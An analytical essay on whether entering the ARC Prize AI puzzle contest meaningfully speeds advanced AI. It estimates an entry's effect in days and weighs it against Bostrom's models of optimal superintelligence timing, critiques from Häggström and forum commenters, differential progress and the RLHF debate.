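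The organisers credit their contests with popularising several ideas, including test-time training. Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's parameters once they release it, but in this method a team briefly retrains a copy of the model on each puzzle's worked examples before asking for the answer. Chollet and colleagues found in 2024 that no system that predicts the answer grid directly scored above 11% without test-time training. The method also produced the best scores of 2024 and 2025.

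Another is the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the worked examples, uses the errors to revise it, and repeats. ARC Prize (2025) verified a loop that the startup Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

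The third idea is that very small networks can do surprisingly well. Chollet and colleagues report that the best paper of 2025 described a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another prizewinning paper described a method that trains a new network, with only 76,000 parameters, from scratch on each puzzle. It solved 20% of the original set.

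Industry has also shown signs of interest. Seven well-funded startups told the organisers in 2024 that they had shifted their priorities towards the puzzles, and several large companies had begun their own projects. By the end of 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had all published ARC-AGI scores for their models.

This is decent evidence that the benchmark influenced the companies, but weaker evidence that the contest did, and weaker still that any one entrant did. The four companies would almost certainly have reported their scores even if the 2025 contest had drawn 1,454 teams, one fewer than it did. Most of the evidence also comes from the organisers, who naturally want their contest to have mattered. Even the organisers say that MindsAI began using test-time training on these puzzles in 2023, the year before the ARC Prize began.

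A rising score also doesn't prove that a company learned a method from the contest. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the puzzles' colours correctly, although the test had given it only numbers. The organisers took this as a strong sign that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. Training on similar puzzles can raise a model's score without making it much better at anything else.

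Commercial models were also beginning to refine their own answers. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96, and Chollet and colleagues found commercial models correcting themselves in their written reasoning. The researchers expected companies to build general versions of the contest's loops into their products. Companies may have done so, but they had good reasons to improve their models' reasoning even without the contest.

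The ARC-AGI-3 games show more clearly who was leading in 2026. Zeng and colleagues note that the best verified score for a commercial model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that later in July the company roughly tripled its score by changing two settings on its existing service. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other compressed long histories to fit in its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records that by 3 September a newer OpenAI model had scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning.

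Contest entries closed two months later, and the winner scored 72.56%. The organisers used a different hidden set of games for each score, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of games is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points.

The winner worked under much tighter limits than teams using commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that contest systems get one graphics processor for nine hours, while teams using commercial models have no time limit. OpenAI's near-perfect run cost about $19,000. The contest therefore showed what people can do cheaply with models that anyone can download. This is a real advance, but a different one from extending what the most capable systems can do.

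In 2024, teams on a second leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, about 1,000 times the computing allowed in the main contest. Their best score was 53.6%, against 55.5% in the main contest. Clever methods on a small machine could match frontier models that year, but not in 2025 or on the games in 2026.

Much of the recent progress in the contest seems to have come from the companies. Tufa Labs, which won the first interim prize for the games, attributed its gains to better underlying models and to letting the model see images of the game. Tools the team built by hand made the results worse. Frieder's system, which runs Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with OpenAI's Codex agent software, scored 87.22% on the puzzles and 75.56% on the games on the public leaderboards. It doesn't retrain the model on the test games, so test-time training was no longer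 necessary for a top-ranked result there. Frieder's finding of "no silver bullet" is also evidence against a large effect from any one entrant. If a high score takes many good choices, each of them helps less without the others.

People can bring methods to industry even when the methods don't spread through papers. In August, NVIDIA (2026) described a system that raised Claude Opus 5's score on the games from 30% to 100%. Co-author Jean-François Puget had also co-written the winning solution to the 2025 contest, and one of his papers was a runner-up in 2024. But he was already working on these puzzles with NVIDIA in 2024, so the company might have built something similar without the contest.

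### Whether small-scale gains carry over

A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, depending partly on the kind of method. Contest scores can't show whether it will, because the hardware limits exclude frontier-sized models.

Software that runs around a model is the easiest to transfer. Poetiq's loop helped models from two companies without any retraining. But such gains can disappear as models improve, because a loop that catches a model's mistakes helps less when the model makes fewer of them. In August NVIDIA needed an elaborate system to get Claude Opus 5 to 100%. Within two weeks ARC Prize had measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% with little more than a way to preserve its reasoning.

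Training methods are harder to transfer. The 7-million-parameter network is about 25,000 times smaller than the 176-billion-parameter model that Frieder started from. Finding out whether its design helps at that size would mean paying for a large training run, and a company would probably do that only if smaller experiments looked promising. Chollet and colleagues similarly thought in 2024 that companies would take a couple of years to build test-time training into products, because it is awkward to give every task its own version of a model.

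I expect most contest methods to help little or not at all at the frontier, and a few to help a lot. This is only a guess, so an entrant with specific evidence about her own method should rely on that evidence instead.

### How quickly a result is overtaken

The best score in the 2025 contest was surpassed within weeks. The contest closed on 3 November with a top score of 24%, and by the time ARC Prize announced the results about a month later, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by 25 December with an OpenAI model, though public puzzles are a weaker test because developers can see them in advance.

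A broader measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they roughly quadruple between the opening of a contest in late March and its close in early November.

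The doubling time can turn an improvement into days. If a method multiplies the frontier's time horizon by g, it is worth

days = 110 × log₂(g)

A 1% improvement equals 1.6 days of ordinary progress, 2% about 3 days, and 10% 15 days. If the method doesn't combine with newer models, they overtake it after that many days. If it does, the frontier stays that many days further ahead than it would otherwise have been, until somebody else finds an equivalent.

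Two criticisms of METR's measure bear on this conversion. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Only the doubling time enters the formula, so this does little damage. (One possible bias, that METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, remains untested.)

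*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Using data on real work inside the companies, Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a contest result stays useful for longer, and each percentage point of improvement is worth more days. With a doubling time of 220 days, a 10% improvement would be worth 30 days.

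### From one entry to a number of days

One entry can make advanced AI arrive sooner only if it introduces a method that others adopt and a frontier company benefits from that method when building general systems. Some of the lead also has to last, since other researchers would eventually have found the method too. Multiplying the chances of these steps by the size of the improvement gives an estimate of the speedup in days.

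| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that others take up the method | 1 in 8,467 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Chance that a frontier company benefits | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Value of the improvement | 1.6 days | 3.1 days | 15 days |
| Share of the lead that lasts | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Time brought forward | 0.02 seconds | 7 seconds | 8 hours |

The first row has some support in the record. The low figure applies if all the teams in 2026 are interchangeable, and the high one applies if the entrant is an eleventh serious contender. The middle figure is about one in 1,000, because the organisers credit 2,885 team entries over two years with roughly three ideas that spread. The other rows are judgements, which readers who disagree can replace with their own.

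An expected-value calculation needs the average of these possibilities, weighted by probability. Suppose a serious entrant assigns a probability of 5% to the high case, 50% to the middle and 45% to the low. Her average is about 25 minutes, more than 200 times the middle estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the high case. Dropping that case as an outlier would repeat the competitor's mistake with the biological weapons estimates.

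Another way to check this is to start with the whole contest. Suppose, generously, that a year's contest brings advanced AI forward by 30 days, and that the benefit rises in proportion to the best score. With exponential scores, an eleventh independent team raises the expected best score by about 3%, or 0.9 days. One more team among 8,466 interchangeable ones adds about half a minute. In both cases, the new team adds less than an equal share of the 30 days because much of its work overlaps with that of other teams.

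Entering a contest could also delay advanced AI slightly, if the entrant would otherwise spend those months improving models at a frontier company. Most people would otherwise do something unrelated to AI, and for them a reasonable range is that one entry makes advanced AI arrive zero to one day sooner. I estimate an average of about half an hour, or 0.02 days, for a serious entrant and a few seconds at most for someone who adapts a public template.

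## What it is worth for advanced AI to arrive sooner or later

If a serious entry brings advanced AI forward by about half an hour, the entrant still needs to know whether that is good or bad. During any delay, people die whom a well-aligned AI might have cured, but an earlier arrival leaves researchers less time to solve alignment. Which matters more depends on how quickly research lowers the risk and on whether people who don't exist yet count.

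In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in detail that launching a superintelligence early can be worth a large risk. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence as a mind far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. The 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. Bostrom leaves for later work an analysis from an impersonal view, which also counts future generations that may or may not exist.

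He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. If it is never launched, he assumes people alive today would live another 40 years on average, roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the launch succeeds, he supposes medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At a constant yearly death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, which here gives about 1,400 years.

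If x is the probability of failure, launching gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − x) years. This is more than 40 when

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

The general version allows for life becoming better as well as longer. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the value of a year of life before and after. Never launching is worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is therefore better when

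x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%, but the assumed lifespan matters far more. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life were also twice as good.

Bostrom said in a reply to comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this model. The 97% is only the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy.

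The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as the permanent servitude one commenter feared if a few powerful people aligned AI to themselves. If a failed launch is as bad as 1,400 good years are good, launching beats 40 ordinary years only when 1,400 × (1 − x) − 1,400x is more than 40, where x is the chance of failure. That requires x to be below about 49%.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while alignment research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's second model, the risk starts at p0 and falls by a fraction g each year, so after t years it is

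P(t) = p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

A launch at time t gives each person an expected

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t))/m1

The first term is the years people live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

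P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The second column of the table applies this rule, and the others give Bostrom's best waiting times for four levels of initial risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at or below | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
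| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who recreated the model spotted the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favour an early launch. If research lowers the risk by only 1% a year, waiting adds little safety while people keep dying. If it lowers the risk by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it but can be short, since a risk of 50% falls to 1% in 1.7 years. Long waits make sense at rates between these extremes, where each year of research helps and many useful years of it remain.

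Even the best launch date in this model can be very dangerous. If the risk that launching AI kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to wait 9.4 years and then launch, when the risk is still 19%.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, so an initial risk that high is not an absurd input. Someone who agrees with him would still need to estimate how fast research lowers the risk before using the table. Depending on that estimate, the answer ranges from launching now to waiting nearly a decade.

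### Impatience and caution

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life counts for 3% less with each year further in the future it is. This reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, so the limit in the go/no-go model drops from 97% to 44%.

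Discounting lengthens the optimal wait most when safety progress is slow. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If progress is 10% a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If progress is 50% a year, the wait stays at 3.9 years because it ends before discounting has much effect.

But impatient people also want a better life to start soon. If life after the launch is twice as good, the 29-year wait disappears again and the 11.3-year wait drops to 6.7 years. If quality of life improves enough, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date earlier.

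Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though the toss leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He therefore gives an extra year less weight the longer the life it is added to, using a rate of decline typical of health economics studies. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The change is small because the rate of decline is mild and the possible gain of 1,400 years is so large.

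### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom's later models separate the time it takes to build an advanced system from any pause before people deploy it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it and use it in their work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. Once the system exists, research lowers the risk by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. From a starting risk of 50%, the five years of early research would lower the risk to 39%, while the first 1.3 years of research with the finished system would lower it to 26% even without the early research. If people could have the system today, the best plan in this scenario would be to take it and then pause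 for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

These rates are assumptions, chosen to show what follows if progress speeds up late. Even if they are right, a contest entrant can contribute to only half of the plan, because her method may make the system arrive sooner but she can't decide whether its owner pauses. Bostrom writes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, and that strong competition leaves less room for anyone to pause. If the owner launches the system as soon as it exists, hurrying means facing the 50% risk rather than 39%.

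### The break-even for a single day

A would-be entrant can change when advanced AI arrives only slightly, so she needs only the value of a small shift. This is easiest to calculate using cumulative hazard, which is risk per unit of time added up over a period. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For small risks, the hazard and the probability are almost equal. For example, a hazard of 0.10 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

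Suppose that N people are alive, that D of them die each day, and that a successful launch would have saved those D people. Delaying the launch by one day then has two effects.

- It costs D × e^(−H) lives in expectation, because the people who die that day lose a future only if AI would have gone well.
- It allows research that cuts the hazard by a small amount ΔH. This raises the chance of survival by e^(−H) × ΔH and so saves N × e^(−H) × ΔH lives.

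These are equal when

ΔH = D/N = 170,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00002

A day's delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses if it cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.002 percentage points, and a year's delay does so if it cuts the hazard by about 0.76 points. This holds even if the cures take two years to develop after the launch, because a day's delay would still postpone them by a day.

The factor e^(−H) cancels, so the break-even reduction in hazard is the same whatever total risk someone assumes, but the corresponding reduction in probability differs. Someone who puts the risk at 50% should welcome a year's delay if research would bring it below 49.6%. Starting from 10%, the risk would have to fall below 9.3%, and from 1%, below 0.25%. For someone who thinks the risk is already very low, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if research would remove most of the remaining risk.

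Small shifts in when AI arrives can still affect many lives. About 3,500 people die every half hour. If research cuts the hazard at twice the break-even rate, bringing AI forward by half an hour saves 3,500 lives and loses 7,000, each multiplied by the chance that AI goes well.

Bostrom gets a different break-even because he assumes much higher mortality. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. Real death rates rise steeply with age, and most people alive now are young, so their risk is low this year and high decades from now. A constant rate can match their average remaining lifespan only by moving many of the later deaths into the next few years. At that death rate, a delay has to cut the hazard by about 2.4 percentage points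 a year to break even.

With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's table recommends waiting 8 months, but the same formula gives about 11 years when the actual death rate of 0.76% is used. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be years rather than months.

Other dangers during a delay push the break-even back up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the hazard of each further step in capability, which a developer stops by pausing, from the hazard of existing systems, to which it remains exposed. If existing AI systems carried a hazard of 0.2 points a year that a later, aligned system would remove, the break-even would rise from 0.76 points to 0.96. A developer that waits may also have more computing power when it resumes, so a delay may change the path of development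 as well as its timing.

A bigger worry is that delaying advanced AI might mean never building it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, that a pause would frighten investors away, and that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Bostrom lists related dangers, such as work moving to secret programmes or a temporary ban becoming permanent. These arguments concern pauses that governments or whole industries impose. One programmer staying out of a contest will not lead anyone to cancel a data centre, so she can use the plain break-even.

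### Counting future generations

The impersonal view changes the calculation because a catastrophe would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom took this view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which he now summarises as showing that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve.

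If humanity could flourish at a steady level for another T years, a one-year delay loses 1/T of that future. With a future of a million years, the delay makes up for this loss if it cuts the hazard by 0.0001 percentage points, about 1/7,600 of the person-affecting figure. With a future of a billion years, a cut of one percentage point would make up for a delay of ten million years.

That comparison assumes the world is otherwise safe. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers add 0.1 points of extinction hazard a year, and an aligned AI would end them, then a year's delay has to cut the AI hazard by at least 0.1 points to avoid raising the total risk. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening a dangerous period, even if it raises the risk in the short term. So the impersonal view can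 favour speed too, but only when safety research is achieving very little or the remaining AI risk is already small.

The next table gives the level of AI risk above which a short delay is worthwhile. The last column uses the invented background hazard of 0.1 points a year. (Adding that hazard to the person-affecting columns would change them only slightly.)

| Yearly fall in AI risk from research | Person-affecting, actual mortality | Person-affecting, Bostrom's mortality | Impersonal |
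|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 69% | 9% |
| 5% | 13% | 32% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and expects research to lower it by 5% a year. If she counts only people alive today, she should favour speed using Bostrom's mortality figures, but delay using actual mortality figures. She should also favour delay on the impersonal view. If she puts the risk at 5%, the two views conflict, and she has to decide how much future generations matter.

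### Wealth against survival

Earlier AI could also make people richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, weighs this gain against the risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

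For example, suppose the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI gives them 10% more consumption but an expected loss of 1% of the value of their lives. Running it is worthwhile as long as they value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption, as they do here.

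As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra spending. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the value of a year of life rises from six years' consumption to ten after 40 years of growth. By then people are 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction along the way is 33%. If extra income loses value faster, so that an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

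Wealth alone is thus a weak reason to take large risks, unless people have an unusually strong desire for more of it. Bostrom notes that the planner in Jones's model accepts much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Unlike extra wealth, extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer, since a rich person can enjoy another decade at least as much as a poor one.

The case for hurrying therefore depends on medical advances that only AI could deliver quickly. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years without it. A commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he tests many values for the speed of safety research. The objection is fair, because any decent chance of effective anti-ageing treatment reduces what people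 would lose by waiting.

### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He objects first that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, which surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make the case for future generations. He also thinks the limits stated in the paper let Bostrom disown its recommendations while politicians and AI executives take them literally.

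Bostrom had answered similar complaints in the forum discussion. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more complex ethical view. Philosophers often work out what follows from one principle before combining it with others. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker defence of the paper's practical advice, "swift to harbor", because the rest of the ethical view could reverse that advice.

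Häggström's second objection is that the paper measures only how long and how well people live, while people have many other preferences. He suspects that the average person would think it mad to ask whether they would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly noted on the forum that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end.

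Bostrom replied that concern for family can favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother may prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they may prefer an earlier one for her sake. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. That may be true among living relatives, but the argument doesn't cover the wish to have grandchildren at all, or for humanity to continue. Bostrom said such wishes belong in the analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

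Another forum user, habryka, challenged Bostrom on this, arguing that governments plan for climate change and nuclear waste over many decades, and that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive went on to lead a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones and often leave future citizens large debts. Both can be right, because people may care much less about the future than about the present and still care a good deal about whether there is one. The paper's model assigns no weight to that concern.

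Giving even modest weight to future generations changes the results. A commenter reran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, purely selfish people would launch after 8 months and expect 1,120 years of life. Giving up 10% of that leaves 1,008 years and lets them wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. Every launch in Bostrom's table was delayed by at least four years.

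The sacrifice allows such a long delay because life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date. In this model, waiting a few extra years shortens each person's life expectancy only slightly, and it can remove much of the danger to everyone who comes later. The exercise doesn't show that people would make the sacrifice, but if they cared even moderately about the future, they would no longer favor Bostrom's early launches.

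### Risk without consent

Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission he thinks suggests an elitist attitude. Unlike a surgeon whose patient has agreed to the operation, a company that launches superintelligence would in effect operate on everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

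Kulveit had raised the same problem with the surgery comparison. Bostrom replied that people can study the costs and benefits of an operation without settling who should decide. He added that the decision process probably won't be very legitimate anyway, so it is useful to ask which way each person should nudge it. That answers the charge that he wants a planner to overrule everyone. But an entrant who nudges AI forward still exposes other people to a risk they haven't accepted, and she isn't entitled to do that just because she expects the process to be illegitimate.

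Average figures also hide how differently people would fare. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year. If she considers only her own survival, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.07 percentage points. For a patient with a 10% chance of dying this year, the delay would have to cut that risk by more than 10 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less time to wait. These differences also make it harder to claim that everyone would consent if they understood the numbers.

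Not everyone has agreed to delay either, including the patient who dies a month before the cure. Whether this matters as much as an imposed risk depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In the forum discussion, a commenter who favoured faster AI argued that a government that blocks medical progress harms the people who die as a result, like someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint. The commenter distinguished this from choosing not to advance medicine oneself.

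By that standard, a programmer who stays out of a contest harms nobody, since she blocks no one else's work, but if she enters, she may help to impose a risk. If she accepts this distinction, she can include it in the break-even calculation by treating a death she causes as k times as bad as one she fails to prevent. Speeding up AI is then acceptable only if the lost research would have cut the hazard by less than 0.76/k percentage points a year, or 0.076 points when k = 10. At that value of k, if research lowers the risk by 5% a year, she should want AI to arrive sooner only if she puts the chance of catastrophe below about 1.5%, compared with 13% if she treats the two kinds of death alike.

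## When the same work advances both alignment and capability

So far, a contest entry has counted only for its small effect on when advanced AI arrives. Some entries also contain ideas that help with alignment. Whether such an entry makes the world safer depends on how much it advances safety relative to capability, which is called differential progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define differential safety progress as technical improvements that raise a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties.

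### A test in days

Suppose a piece of work brings advanced AI forward by c days. It also advances alignment by a days, meaning that it cuts the cumulative hazard by as much as the whole field of alignment research would in that time. Let h be the hazard that the field removes each day. The alignment contribution removes a × h. The speed-up takes c days of research away from everyone else, which leaves c × h in place. The work therefore makes a catastrophe less likely when

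a × h > c × h

The h cancels, so the break-even ratio of a to c is 1, which means the work has to advance alignment by at least as many days as it advances capability.

The person-affecting view sets a lower bar, because an earlier arrival also saves people who would have died waiting. Those lives are worth 0.76 percentage points of hazard a year. If research removes R points a year, the test becomes

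a/c > 1 − 0.76/R

The break-even ratio is 0.62 when R is 2 points and 0.24 when R is 1 point. When R is below 0.76 points, the ratio is negative and the work passes even if it does nothing for alignment, because on those figures speed is good in itself.

A serious ARC Prize entrant's work brings AI forward by half an hour on average. If R is 2 points, her speed-up leaves about 0.0001 points of hazard in place, and the alignment side of her entry has to remove at least that much. If 1,000 people do alignment research full time and she is as productive as the average one, she would need 500 hours of calendar time, or about three weeks at an ordinary working pace, to match the field's progress in half an hour. On the person-affecting view, she would need about 13 days. Both figures double if a newcomer adds only half as much as the average researcher because her ideas overlap with other people's.

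A few weeks of good alignment work can make up for months spent on an entry. But that work counts in the entry's favour only if she wouldn't have done it otherwise, and adding a paragraph about safety to the end of a paper on puzzle-solving doesn't amount to three weeks of alignment research.

### The case against withdrawing

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes much further. It argues from six premises that people who worry about AI hurt their own cause when they avoid capability work for fear of speeding it up.

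1. Only a government can slow everyone down. A voluntary agreement between companies, or one person's decision to stay out, affects only people who are already worried.

2. While most AI researchers are unworried, people who stay out can delay AI but can't stop it. The author gives no figure for the delay and leaves readers to choose their own.

3. If worried people leave capability work, less careful people will build AGI. The author thought in 2023 that the leading companies were likely to build it with great caution.

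4. Alignment research gets worse. It loses jobs, computing power and access to the newest models, and the people who build those models stop reading its results.

5. Warnings about AI are credible because leading AI scientists make them. If the worried scientists leave the field, any government that considers a pause will hear from the remaining experts that there is no need for one.

6. Nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning something about how to build a general intelligence. Someone who avoids every alignment topic with a use in capability will therefore avoid the topics most likely to succeed.

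The author concludes that nearly every form of individual withdrawal does more harm than good.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments. He accepted most of these as real downsides but wanted people to weigh them case by case. Someone who joins an AI company to promote safety, for example, should keep checking what she is working on, whether she is speaking up for what she meant to, and whether her colleagues are changing her views in ways she wouldn't endorse. Byrnes doubted that alignment research depends on having the newest models. He also noted that experts disagree about whether even very careful developers would succeed.

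The author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to make AI safer. People fear making things worse more than they value making them better, the author wrote, so they distrust uncertain benefits and readily believe in uncertain harms. Byrnes replied that extra time is one of the things that make AI safer, and that a person who has decided to ignore speed can't distinguish actions that speed AI up slightly and help safety a lot from actions that speed it up a lot and help safety only slightly. The author concluded that withdrawal is a bad trade on almost any view of what a delay is worth.

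Byrnes has the stronger argument. The author claims that a exceeds c for almost everyone who works on capability, without estimating either. The premises about caution and credibility are also doubtful. If one person's departure barely delays AI, her presence probably barely changes how careful a company is or what experts believe, and the author gives no reason to think the second effect is larger.

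Other commenters disputed particular premises. One argued that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio are credible partly because they don't work for the leading companies. The author replied that the two earned their credibility by publishing ordinary AI research, which worried students are now told not to do. The commenter thought the effect of that advice would take decades to matter. Another commenter, who believes the best alignment work is theoretical and needs no large models, described an asymmetry. Following the theorists' caution if they are wrong slows alignment research, but it slows capability research more. Ignoring their caution if they are right speeds up capability in return for less useful alignment work.

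Several of the premises hardly apply to someone considering a contest. An ARC Prize entrant has no say in how a company releases its models and no access to unreleased ones, though a prize might make her warnings slightly more credible. The sixth premise matters most to her because it implies that good alignment ideas will often raise scores too.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) advanced both alignment and capability. People pick which of two answers from a model they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The resulting model follows instructions better, insults people less, and is much easier to sell.

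Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help with alignment, and he defends that decision in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients. He also thinks that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. His wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

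A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* thought the effect was far larger. The critic estimated that ChatGPT, released two months earlier, had done as much for capability as $10 billion of extra investment, and that at least half of that was due to RLHF. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to a convenient interface, an easy public release and a better underlying model. He thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF, and considered its behavior bad enough to make it commercially unusable. Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

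Christiano and the critic were closer on the total effect than this suggests. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. If RLHF accounts for half of the critic's estimate, its share is four to eight weeks.

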